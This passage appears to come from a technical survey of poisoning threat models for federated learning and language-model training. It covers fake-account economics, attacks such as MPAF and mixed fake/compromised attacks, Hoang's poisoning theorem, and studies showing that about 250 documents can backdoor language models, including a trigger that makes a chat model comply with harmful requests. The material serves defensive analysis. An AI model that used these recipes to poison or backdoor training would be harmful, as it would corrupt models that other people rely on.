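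- If the system doesn't test all identities at the same time, one attacker can create any number of them by reusing the same resources for each in turn.
- If the system admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, then q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.
- Even one attacker with minimal resources can multiply if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and q = 50, the attacker divides the members into 20 groups, passes each group's test under a different name, and ends up with 20 accepted identities.

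Robust aggregation rules count identities, so these results bear directly on f. By Douceur's rule, if each attacker can run g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of false identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest parties. With φ = 10% and g = 10, that is 1%. The rule is too strict when φ is large, because false identities also enlarge the total. With φ = 50% and g = 10, the rule gives a limit of 5%, but attackers control half of all identities only when they make up one party in eleven, or 9%.

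A federated learning server or a web platform does have a central operator who could check every identity. In practice, many platforms rely on someone else's check by asking for a phone number that can receive a code. Douceur called such arrangements implicit certification and warned that unrelated changes elsewhere can undermine them. His example was a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, just as a proposed new addressing scheme was about to make addresses easier to get. The phone check also has the second weakness on the list, because the attacker needs each number only until the code arrives.

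### Three ways to be dishonest

Fake accounts, compromised participants and genuine users with a stake in the result can all send false reports. These attacks differ in how much they cost and what the attacker knows.

| | Fake account | Compromised participant | Genuine user with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | Often cents; one computer can imitate many phones | Malware, or payment for access to an infected device | None, since the account already exists |
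| Knowledge | The models the server sends out | Also the owner's genuine data | Their own data and whatever the system publishes |
| Possible reports | Anything the server accepts | False updates if the attacker controls the software, otherwise false data | Usually only data, through the ordinary interface |
| Effect on the count | Adds a dishonest participant | Turns an honest participant into a dishonest one | Was in the count all along |

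The last row affects how to calculate the dishonest share of participants. An attacker who adds F fake accounts to N genuine participants controls F/(N + F) of the total, while one who hijacks C of the N genuine accounts controls C/N. With 1,000 genuine participants, reaching 30% takes 429 fake accounts or 300 hijacked ones, and reaching half takes 1,000 fake accounts or 500 hijacked ones.

Genuine users with a stake fit the Byzantine model badly. Suppose ten people rate a restaurant from 0 to 10 and the system publishes the average. Nine ratings average 6, and the tenth person thinks the restaurant deserves an 8. An honest rating makes the average 6.2, but a rating of 10 makes it 6.4, which is closer to this person's opinion. Everyone whose opinion differs from the average has the same motive to exaggerate. If exaggeration counts as dishonesty, f may be close to n, and then no guarantee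 applies.

Yet these users are much less dangerous than f arbitrary liars, because each of them wants only to move the result towards their own view. A threat model can describe them by what they want and how far they would exaggerate, and leave f for attackers who may send anything. (Some aggregation rules also make exaggeration pointless.)

Companies can have a stake too. When competing banks train a shared model, each could gain if the others' predictions got slightly worse. But unlike a diner who exaggerates, a bank that sabotages the model risks a lawsuit.

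### The case for a very small f

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that research on federated learning has assumed far too many attackers. Earlier studies of attacks that lower accuracy for everyone typically had 50 to 100 participants, and the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of them. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled a quarter of them would need 250 million phones.

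Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of attackers at no more than 0.1% for those who can only supply false data, and 0.01% for those who send false updates. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The second figure is lower because an attacker who sends false updates has to break into the phone's software, avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. They estimate that buying a phone for this purpose costs about $25, and add that a team with the necessary skills could make money more directly from stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware.

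They then tested how much damage such small shares can do on three data sets, including FEMNIST (handwritten characters, sorted by writer) and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

| Data set | No attack | False data, 0.1% | False updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
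| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but for FEMNIST the results section reports a loss of about 5 points from false data and about 2 from false updates, so the exact damage is uncertain.

Shejwalkar and colleagues seem too generous when they conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They say that a fall from 85% to around 80% would be significant for a commercial service, and the table shows losses of nine and ten points from one participant in 10,000.

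The conclusion also depends on how many participants the server draws per round. The experiments used 25 to 50. If the server draws 50 and one participant in 10,000 is compromised, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and the model can recover in between. The paper mentions real systems that draw up to 5,000, where about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. Under plain averaging, a single attacker can wreck the model.

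Their evidence for defences that need little computation is stronger. With the clipped mean, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum, the realistic shares of attackers reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three data sets. In most settings the loss stayed below one point even when 1% of participants were compromised. In a longer test, 0.1% of participants sent false updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected with the trimmed mean and MultiKrum, and fell by less than five points with the clipped mean.

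Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also worked well against false data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1% of participants compromised, false data did almost no harm, even with plain averaging and attackers who each supplied a thousand times as much data as an average participant.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unrealistic in groups of up to about a hundred institutions, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In their tests with 50 institutions, false data from a small share of the institutions' customers had no effect.

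These numbers apply only to attacks on overall accuracy, not to attacks that aim for a single chosen error, such as making a model take a sandal for a sneaker. They also apply only if the operator has already kept fake accounts out. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

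### Fakes that all pull the same way

Cao and Gong (2022) drop that last assumption in *MPAF*. Their attacker cannot break into any phone but can imitate many on one computer with free software. The fake phones have no genuine data. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule or the learning rate, and sees only the models that the server sends to its participants.

That is enough for a model-targeted attack. The attacker picks a bad target model w′, such as one with random parameters, and in every round each fake sends

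λ · (w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current model and λ is a large number, a million in most of the experiments. The update points from the current model straight to the target.

With 1,000 genuine participants and ten fakes, plain averaging produced a model no better than random guessing. Against the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 percentage points, and 250 fakes lowered it by 49. Cao and Gong report these numbers of fakes as 10% and 25% of the number of genuine participants, which is 9% and 20% of all participants.

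The trimmed mean fails against such crude updates, even though Cao and Gong told the server how many fakes there were, because the rule trims both ends. Suppose ten honest updates in some coordinate are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.5, and two fakes each send a million. A trimmed mean with f = 2 drops both fakes, but it also drops the honest 1 and 2, and returns 6.5. As in *A Little Is Enough*, such errors add up because they keep pointing the same way. Two simpler attacks, one of them with random updates, lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on Purchase by at most 4 points, and Cao and Gong suspect this is because the attacks' errors partly cancelled out.

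Clipping long updates before trimming them helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 fakes, the best threshold gave 68% accuracy, compared with 85% without an attack. A stricter threshold weakened the fakes further but also shortened the honest updates, so the model learned less.

Random selection of participants gave no protection either, because the fakes made up the same share on average whether the server drew 1% of the participants per round or all of them. Cao and Gong also dispute the claim that plain averaging is safe when attackers are rare. They argue that an attacker drawn near the end of training can ruin the model, and that security should cover this case even if it is unlikely.

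Shejwalkar and colleagues find little harm when one participant in a thousand is an attacker and the server uses a robust rule, while Cao and Gong find a lot when one in eleven is. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different shares of attackers. The papers disagree about which share a real attacker can reach. One in eleven means 100 fakes per 1,000 genuine participants, so an attacker would need 100 million fake phones for Gboard but only 100 for a new app with 1,000 users.

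### What a little genuine data adds

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, place both assumptions on one spectrum. At one end, an attacker compromises less than 1% of the participants in a well-protected system such as Gboard. At the other, fakes make up more than 10% of the participants in a system with weak identity checks. (Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2022 paper that argued for very small shares.)

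A mixed attacker falls between these extremes, compromising a handful of genuine participants and adding many fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the few genuine images those participants hold and gives the synthetic images to the fake accounts. The attacker can then use these accounts to estimate what honest updates look like and send false ones that the aggregation rule accepts.

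The main experiment split CIFAR-10 among 1,000 participants, and the server drew 25 of them each round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when about 10% of all participants were dishonest.

| Attacker | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipped mean | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fakes | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fakes | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 35.2 |
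| 5 compromised, 106 fakes | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 34.1 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 37.1 | 49.3 |

MultiKrum easily detected the ignorant fakes, which used the attack from *MPAF*. When a single compromised participant was added, it no longer detected them easily, even though that participant had only one airplane picture and none from three of the ten classes. With five compromised participants, the mixed attack did nearly as much damage as 100 compromised participants, at a twentieth of the price.

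The generator is essential. When the fakes copied the images of the five compromised participants, MultiKrum lost only 6.5 points. The other three rules lost between 5 and 11 points, less than they lost to fakes with no data. Copied images lead to nearly identical updates, and the attacker learns little from them about how much honest updates vary.

The gain was smaller on FEMNIST. With 10% dishonest participants, MultiKrum lost 0.3 points when all the attackers were fake, 4.6 when the attacker combined fakes with four compromised participants out of 3,400, and 5.7 when all the attackers were compromised participants. With 30%, the losses were 1.9, 25.2 and 39.6 points. Under the clipped mean with the same threshold as in the table, the four compromised participants added almost nothing to the loss at 10%.

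The costs in the table are assumptions. Mozaffari and colleagues suppose that access to an infected device costs $1 and that one such device in a hundred has the right app with genuine data. An attacker who needs 100 devices with that data must buy access to 10,000, which costs $10,000. If the app were on one device in ten, the same attack would cost $1,000. If similar data are publicly available, as photographs of common objects are, the attacker doesn't have to compromise anyone's device. For such tasks, a threat model should assume that even an attacker with only fake accounts knows roughly what honest data look like.

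### From a budget to a number

For a system that anyone can join, a simple formula turns a budget into a number of fakes:

fakes = budget × survival rate / price per account

The survival rate is the share of purchased accounts that still work when the attacker needs them. For example, an attacker who spends $1,000 on accounts at $0.50 each buys 2,000 of them, and at a survival rate of one half has 1,000 working fakes.

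If the platform has 10,000 genuine raters, these 1,000 fakes make up 9% of the 11,000 accounts, well below the share that the usual robust rules tolerate. With F fakes and N genuine participants, the error floor f/(n − f) equals F/N, so the unavoidable error here is a tenth of the largest honest disagreement.

But few people rate any particular item. If all 1,000 fake accounts rate an item with 50 genuine ratings, they supply 1,000 of its 1,050 ratings, or 95%. No rule can guarantee anything once fakes reach half, and an attacker who cares only about this item can reach half with 50 fakes, which cost $50 at these prices. Because one account can rate any number of items, an attacker with all 1,000 has a majority on every item with fewer than 1,000 genuine ratings.

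An honest majority overall is therefore not enough to protect a model that learns about each item separately, because what it learns about an item comes mainly from the people who rated it. The same applies to a keyboard that learns a rare language from a few hundred speakers. For such models, N in the formulas should be the number of genuine participants who contribute to the part of the model that the attacker wants to change.

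Genuine users with a stake also gather where the stakes are. Suppose ten of the 50 ratings come from friends of the owner who will report whatever the owner asks. They make up 20% of the ratings before any fakes arrive. Only 40 honest raters remain, so the owner needs 30 fakes instead of 50 to reach one half, and the cost falls from $50 to $30. More generally, if C of the N genuine participants are compromised and S others act for the attacker, the dishonest share is

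(F + C + S) / (N + F)

### What accounts cost

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message. On an open market, sellers receive these codes on a buyer's behalf for a fee, and they advertise their prices. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks this market daily for more than 500 platforms. It accompanies a study in the journal Science, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

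The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025. It was $0.08 for Grindr and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. COTSI's *Methodology* puts the typical price at around 50 cents, the figure used above, but that is clearly too high for most of the large platforms.

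The next table applies the formula to some of these prices, again with an illustrative budget of $1,000 and a survival rate of one half.

| Price per account | Example | Working fakes | Share beside 10,000 genuine raters | Share beside 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | 6,250 | 38% | 99% |
| $0.10 | X, Instagram | 5,000 | 33% | 99% |
| $0.26 | US average | 1,923 | 16% | 97% |
| $0.50 | COTSI's typical price | 1,000 | 9% | 95% |
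| $1.02 | WhatsApp | 490 | 5% | 91% |
| $4.93 | Japanese average | 101 | 1% | 67% |

The fake accounts' overall share varies widely with the price per account, and at eight cents it is close to one half. On the small item, fake accounts are the majority even at Japanese prices.

A defender should normally use the lowest price that the platform's rules allow, not the price in its home country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the visible phone number shows where an account comes from, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local account. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, which suggests that some buyers do this. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook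 and Instagram.

A high price for new accounts may also lead attackers to use existing ones. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that an authority that certifies identities must also detect and revoke stolen ones, or the certificates lose their value. Sellers already offer accounts that have passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese wholesaler of TikTok accounts that lists some as verified under a real name, and a shop that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. The formula should therefore use the price of the cheapest account that would work for the attack, whether it is new, stolen or second-hand.

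### How many survive

The survival rate accounts for both failed registrations and accounts that the platform later deletes. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. The difference came largely from the phone numbers. Platforms now block many of the cheap virtual ones, but numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. If half the registered accounts last long enough, the overall survival rate is about 10% with the first seller and 45% with the second. In the illustration, that leaves 210 and 900 working fakes, provided the sellers also charge for failed attempts.

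NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has tested whether fake activity stays online by buying likes, comments and views and checking what remains. Its report *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* found that more than 96% of the purchased activity was still online after four weeks. Most of it was views, however, and activity can outlast the account that produced it.

The centre repeated the test between September and November 2025 and published the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the centre paid about €252 for activity from more than 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms. After four weeks, most of these accounts were still active on most platforms, but VKontakte, a Russian social network, had removed 96%. A survival rate of one half is therefore a low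 estimate for most of these platforms and far too high for VKontakte. At VKontakte's survival rate of 4%, the illustrative $1,000 leaves 80 working fake accounts. They make up less than 1% of the accounts on a platform with 10,000 genuine raters, but 62% of the accounts rating the item with 50 genuine raters.

In this experiment, each account cost less than one cent, about a tenth of the price of the cheapest verification in the Cambridge data. The buyers paid only for activity, and the sellers kept the accounts. If a fake account only has to leave one rating, an attacker can rent it too, and the formula should use the rental price. Fake accounts that have to take part in training for weeks probably cost more.

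The supply of fake accounts is unlikely to limit an attacker. In October 2025, Europol and police from several countries shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries (Security Affairs, *SIMCARTEL operation*). They seized about 40,000 active SIM cards. The case involved more than 49 million accounts (TechRadar, *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*), or over 1,200 per seized card, although the service may have used up many other cards over the years.

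Language models may raise the survival rate, since they let fake accounts write varied and plausible messages. The University of Cambridge cites an earlier study of a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, and its researchers say such networks are becoming harder to spot. The mixed attacker's generator similarly made its fakes look like honest participants. These sources include no measurement of how much longer AI-written accounts survive, so any figure is a guess. If the rate rose from 50% to 90%, the illustrative $1,000 would pay for 1,800 working fakes instead of 1,000. Among 10,000 genuine raters, their share of the total would rise from 9% to 15%.

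## Allow for the size of the model and the amount of data

An attacker's budget pays for a certain number of accounts or documents, but most robustness guarantees depend on the share the attacker controls. If 1,000 fake accounts each contribute one document, they supply 10% of a dataset of 10,000 documents but only one in a million of a dataset of a billion. Whether the smaller share can do harm depends on the attacker's goal. To change a model's ordinary predictions, the attacker has to outweigh the honest data about the same inputs, so the share matters. If the goal is to make the model react to a phrase that never appears in honest data, there is little to outweigh, and a fixed number of documents may be enough regardless of the dataset's size.

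The number of parameters matters too. Larger linear models can be easier to manipulate, even when a robust aggregation rule protects the training.

### Manipulation despite a robust rule

Hoang considers a server that computes a gradient for every data point and combines these gradients with the geometric median or the clipped mean. There are H honest data points and P poisoned ones, and the model has D parameters. The main theorem assumes that:

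- the model is a linear or logistic regression
- the honest feature vectors are independent draws from an isotropic distribution, which favours no direction over any other
- D ≥ 1,024
- H ≥ 6272 · D · ln D
- D ≥ 169 · H²/P²

For any target model there is then, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/D, a set of P poisoned points that makes the target a stationary point, where the aggregated gradient is zero. The last condition is the same as

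P/H ≥ 13/√D

The sufficient share therefore falls as the model grows. It is 13% with 10,000 parameters, 1.3% with a million and 0.13% with 100 million.

With an honest majority, both rules limit the damage in any one round, but the theorem shows that this limit does not restrict which models training can stop at. More accurate labels would not help, because the theorem holds whatever labels the honest points have.

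### Honest data pull in all directions

In linear and logistic regression, the gradient of a data point is a multiple of its feature vector. When the dimension D is high, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. For example, if a vector of length 1 has 10,000 coordinates, their squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.01. An honest data point therefore moves the model only slightly towards the correct parameters and mostly perpendicular to that direction. An attacker can choose feature vectors that point exactly in the direction the attack needs, and Hoang estimates that this makes a poisoned point about √D times as influential as an honest one.

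Each gradient pulls the geometric median towards itself with a force of one unit, and the median lies where these forces balance. A gradient that coincides with the median can supply a force of up to one unit in any direction. If the poisoned data fit the target model perfectly, all P poisoned gradients are zero at the target. Zero is then the geometric median exactly when the honest gradients pull on it with a combined force of at most P.

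Suppose there are 10,000 honest points and 10,000 parameters, and the honest labels contain no noise. The average useful component of an honest pull is about 0.8/√D, or 0.008, so the useful components add up to 80. The sideways components largely cancel and leave a force of about √10,000 = 100. The two are perpendicular, so the total is √(80² + 100²), or about 128. Thus 128 poisoned points can hold 10,000 honest ones in balance. In general, the attacker needs about

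P ≈ √(H + 0.64 · H²/D)

If the model has far more parameters than there are honest points, the first term dominates and about √H poisoned points are enough. For a million honest points, that is about 1,000.

Hoang points out that in linear regression, the poisoned features can come from the same distribution as the honest ones, with labels that agree with the target model. A filter that checks only features would not find them.

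### The case of 1% poison

With a poisoning share of 1%, H/P is 100 and the threshold is 169 · 100², or 1.69 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if their training data come from the web.

However, the theorem also requires H ≥ 6272 · D · ln D. For 1.69 million parameters, that is about 152 billion honest data points, alongside 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Very few linear models are trained on that much data.

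For smaller H, Hoang gives the alternative condition P ≥ 728√(H ln D). The proof in the paper's appendix leads to 728√(2H ln D), so the published formula seems to lack a factor of √2. The table compares several ways of calculating P for a model with 1.69 million parameters and a billion honest points.

| Basis | Poisoned points | Poisoning share |
|---|---|---|
| Published condition for smaller H | 87 million | 8.7% |
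| The same with the missing √2 | 123 million | 12% |
| The proof's bound before its last simplification | 19 million | 1.9% |
| Estimate from the balance of forces | 0.6 million | 0.06% |

The last row is an approximation without a guaranteed probability, but it is close to what an attacker on noise-free linear regression needs. The proof has to allow for unlucky draws and uses generous constants, such as 12 where the estimate has 0.8. A defender should therefore not treat 1.69 million parameters as a safe size. By the estimate, a share of 1% is enough once a model has about 6,400 parameters, if honest data are plentiful.

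When data and parameters grow together, the estimated number of poisoned points rises but their share of the data falls, so neither a fixed count nor a fixed share describes this attacker. With 20 honest points per parameter, the estimate is 16,600 poisoned points (0.083%) for a model with a million parameters and 166,000 (0.0083%) for one with 100 million.

### A stationary point is not yet a destination

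The theorem proves that the target can be a stationary point, but it doesn't prove that training will reach it. In noise-free linear regression, the correct model is also a stationary point, because all the honest gradients are zero there and honest points are in the majority. The theorem doesn't show whether training will approach the target or the correct model.

Data points whose features are all zero are an extreme example of this gap. Such points have a zero gradient at every model. Under the geometric median, P of them satisfy the theorem for any target chosen in advance, but they only stop training at its starting point. This sabotages training but doesn't give the attacker the model they wanted.

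The analysis also assumes isotropic features, which are rare in real data. If a few directions carry most of the variation, honest gradients overlap more, and the number of parameters overstates the effective dimension. The analysis further assumes that the attacker fully controls the poisoned features. Hoang estimates that an attacker who can only flip labels does √D times less harm in high dimension. Limiting the size of the features may not help much, because the attack relies on the direction of the gradients.

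The proof for logistic regression with the clipped mean has a gap because it relies on the same faulty gradient inversion step as the claim about a single poisoned point. The proof for the geometric median is not affected, since blank points provide the zero gradients it needs.

Regularisation can prevent an attacker from reaching some target models. If the server adds the penalty (λ/2)‖α‖² to the loss and clips gradients to norm Δ, no model with norm greater than Δ/λ can be a stationary point, because the mean of the clipped gradients has norm at most Δ. The attacker may still be able to reach targets with smaller norms.

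For neural networks, Hoang suggests, based only on an informal argument, that a classifier is at risk once D is of the order of the number of classes times H²/P², ignoring logarithmic factors. A proof would have to show that poisoned data can produce the required gradients and that honest gradients spread evenly over all directions. Neither is true in general, and Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher.

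### Training with fewer features

If additional parameters help the attacker, the defender can train a smaller model. Hoang tests this defence, called dimension reduction, by discarding some of the features before training. The model loses whatever it could have learned from those features in honest data, but poisoned data can no longer affect it through them.

The first experiments used simulated data in which the correct coefficient of the k-th feature was 1/√k, so early features mattered most. There were 5,000 honest points, with 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The model used only the first d features. The server combined gradients with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, and the attacker sent large false gradients that pushed the model away from the correct one.

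As d increased, the error first fell, because the model had more information, and then rose until the trained model was worse than one with all its parameters set to zero. The best d was smaller when there was more poisoned data. Two poisoned points among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression under the trimmed mean. One likely reason is that the largest models had as many parameters as there were honest points, so the honest data barely constrained the parameters in some directions.

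Dimension reduction discards useful information even if the defender knows which features matter most. In the simulated linear model, the first 500 of the 5,000 features account for about three-quarters of the sum of squared coefficients, and the first 50 for half.

Hoang found the same pattern on images of digits and clothing. The classifier used d randomly generated features of each image, with ten parameters per feature, and the server used the trimmed mean. With at most 1% poison, models of intermediate size did best and the largest did very poorly.

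These experiments support the trade-off between accuracy and security, but they don't test the theorem, because they used aggregation rules that the theorem doesn't cover and false gradients instead of poisoned data. The best d also depends on the amount of poison, which the defender has to guess.

Grouping data by source may allow larger models. If the server first averages the gradients of each account's data and then applies a robust rule to the accounts, an attacker gains nothing by uploading more data from the same account. Each honest account's gradient is also more informative, because it averages over many data points. Hoang conjectures that with 100 data points per honest account, the threshold rises to about 100 times as many parameters, where H and P now count accounts. The conjecture is unproven and assumes that honest accounts agree about the correct labels.

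### 250 documents in models of different sizes

Research on poisoning language models had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under this assumption, attacks would become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

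They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, which makes 72 models.

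The attack was meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the phrase on 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

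| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack had required a constant share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

Souly and colleagues obtained similar results in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had trained on. The attack needed more examples when they were concentrated in a few batches. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps with poisoned data to learn the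 backdoor.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused. A similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

There is strong evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant for these behaviours and model sizes, but more complex behaviours might take more than 250. The Pythia backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean data. The pretraining experiments did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant.

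### A new reaction and a changed opinion

The earlier regression example helps explain why a backdoor can need only a fixed number of poisoned points. Suppose the prediction is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is 1 only if a trigger is present. All the honest points have x₂ = 0 and y = 2. The attacker adds one point with x₂ = 1 and y = 10.

The model θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 8 fits all the data perfectly, whether there are a hundred honest points or a billion. The honest data do not constrain θ₂, so they do not hinder the attack. Raising θ₁ from 2 to 5 is much harder. With labels of at most 10, it takes 60 poisoned points per 100 honest ones, as calculated earlier.

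The attacker may still need more than one example because training changes the parameters gradually. Suppose the server processes one data point at a time with a learning rate of 0.01, and enough honest points lie between the poisoned ones to keep θ₁ near 2. Each poisoned point then closes 1% of the remaining gap between θ₂ and 8, so halving the gap takes 69 poisoned points. Adding more honest points doesn't change that number. A language model has no separate parameter for each phrase, so the comparison is only approximate, and training on clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor.

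A coordinate-wise median would stop the attack in this example, because almost all the gradients for θ₂ are zero. But it would also prevent the model from learning any feature that occurs in only a few honest examples.

Planting a backdoor and producing an arbitrary target model are therefore different goals. The backdoor attacker accepts any model that behaves normally and reacts to the trigger, and a great many models do. An attacker with a fixed target needs every parameter to take a particular value, including those that the honest data strongly constrain. So the result on 250 documents does not imply that 250 documents can produce any model the attacker wants, and the large numbers in Hoang's theorem do not protect against a backdoor.

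For overall damage, the poisoned share of the data is the natural measure, but its effect depends on the model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a controlled share ε of poisoned tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C · εᵃ. Both the constant C and the exponent a increased with model size and changed during training, so the harm a given share does to a small model can't be assumed to be the same for a large one.

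The exponent a was not a whole number, whereas the simplest theory predicts 2. If the loss is smooth and training ends at its minimum, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat at the minimum, so the damage grows like ε², and removing nine-tenths of the poison reduces it a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues analysed a regression in which rare, extreme data points carry useful information and the server limits their influence. In that regression, the exponent depends on the ratio of parameters to data. For one choice of how common extreme values are, it is 2/3 if parameters and data grow in proportion, and 3/2 if data are far more plentiful. Removing nine-tenths of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of only about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. The link between this regression and language models is a hypothesis.

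Changing a model's opinion is closer to shifting θ₁ than to planting a trigger, because ordinary text also discusses the subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all tokens.

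For a fixed share of poisoned training data, the shift in preference was roughly the same across model sizes, especially at the higher shares. A share of 0.01% is about 260,000 tokens for the smallest model and 5.2 million for the largest, so twenty times as much poisoned data had about the same effect. This suggests that the share matters for opinions, but it is not a direct test because the experiment did not hold the number of poisoned documents constant as the models grew.

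Graf and colleagues also trained their models to follow instructions, using clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. In contrast, Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though those backdoors did not come from pretraining. A threat model should therefore specify whether the defender tests the model before or after this later training.

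### The argument that large models cannot be secure

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. They write that such models learn from user-generated data, memorise much of it in a huge number of parameters, and serve users who differ widely. They argue that securing such a model is unlikely to be easier than estimating the mean of the users' vectors when some users lie, and that this estimate cannot be accurate if honest users disagree strongly.

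The mathematical part is a version of the earlier limit on accuracy. If honest users' vectors can lie anywhere within a distance R of zero, and f of N users may be dishonest, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than R · f/(N − f). El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that R grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters. Under that assumption, if one user in a thousand is dishonest and the model has a trillion parameters, no rule can guarantee a squared error below about a million.

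The squared error is large mainly because it adds up a trillion coordinates. With R = √d, the radius is a million and the unavoidable error is a thousand, or 0.1% of the radius. If that error were spread evenly over the parameters, it would be 0.001 for each. The squared error also doesn't measure how much worse the model's answers become.

The bound depends on model size only through the assumption about R, so if honest disagreement does not grow with d, neither does the bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give users' small datasets as one reason to expect growth. If a user contributes m data points, sampling noise moves their average gradient by about σ√(d/m), where σ is the noise in each coordinate. But the proof requires f honest users who all hold the same extreme vector. Independent noise hardly ever produces this in high dimension, because random vectors there are nearly perpendicular.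 The bound therefore grows only if groups of honest users share real differences that get larger as the model does.

Some differences of this kind surely exist, since people complete the sentence "vaccines are" in different ways. But the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that no training method can guarantee high accuracy for every possible set of honest users, not that every large language model is insecure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the result extends from mean estimation to language models, but they do not prove it. They also acknowledge a known exception, when the honest users are a majority and have plenty of data from one distribution.

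They also object to the Byzantine model because genuine users write hate speech and spread misinformation too, so a method that recovers the honest average perfectly would still learn from such text. This objection does not depend on the size of the model being trained.

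## Match the defences to the threat model and test them

Every defence rests on an assumption about the attacker. The median, for example, works only if most participants are honest, and limiting the length of updates helps only against attacks that use long ones. A defender therefore has to combine defences so that each one ensures that an assumption behind the others holds, and then test the combination against an attacker who knows it.

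### Identity: who can take part

An attacker who can open enough accounts can take away the honest majority that robust aggregation rules need. The most direct remedy is to admit only participants with verified identities, which is easiest when they are institutions that need a licence anyway.

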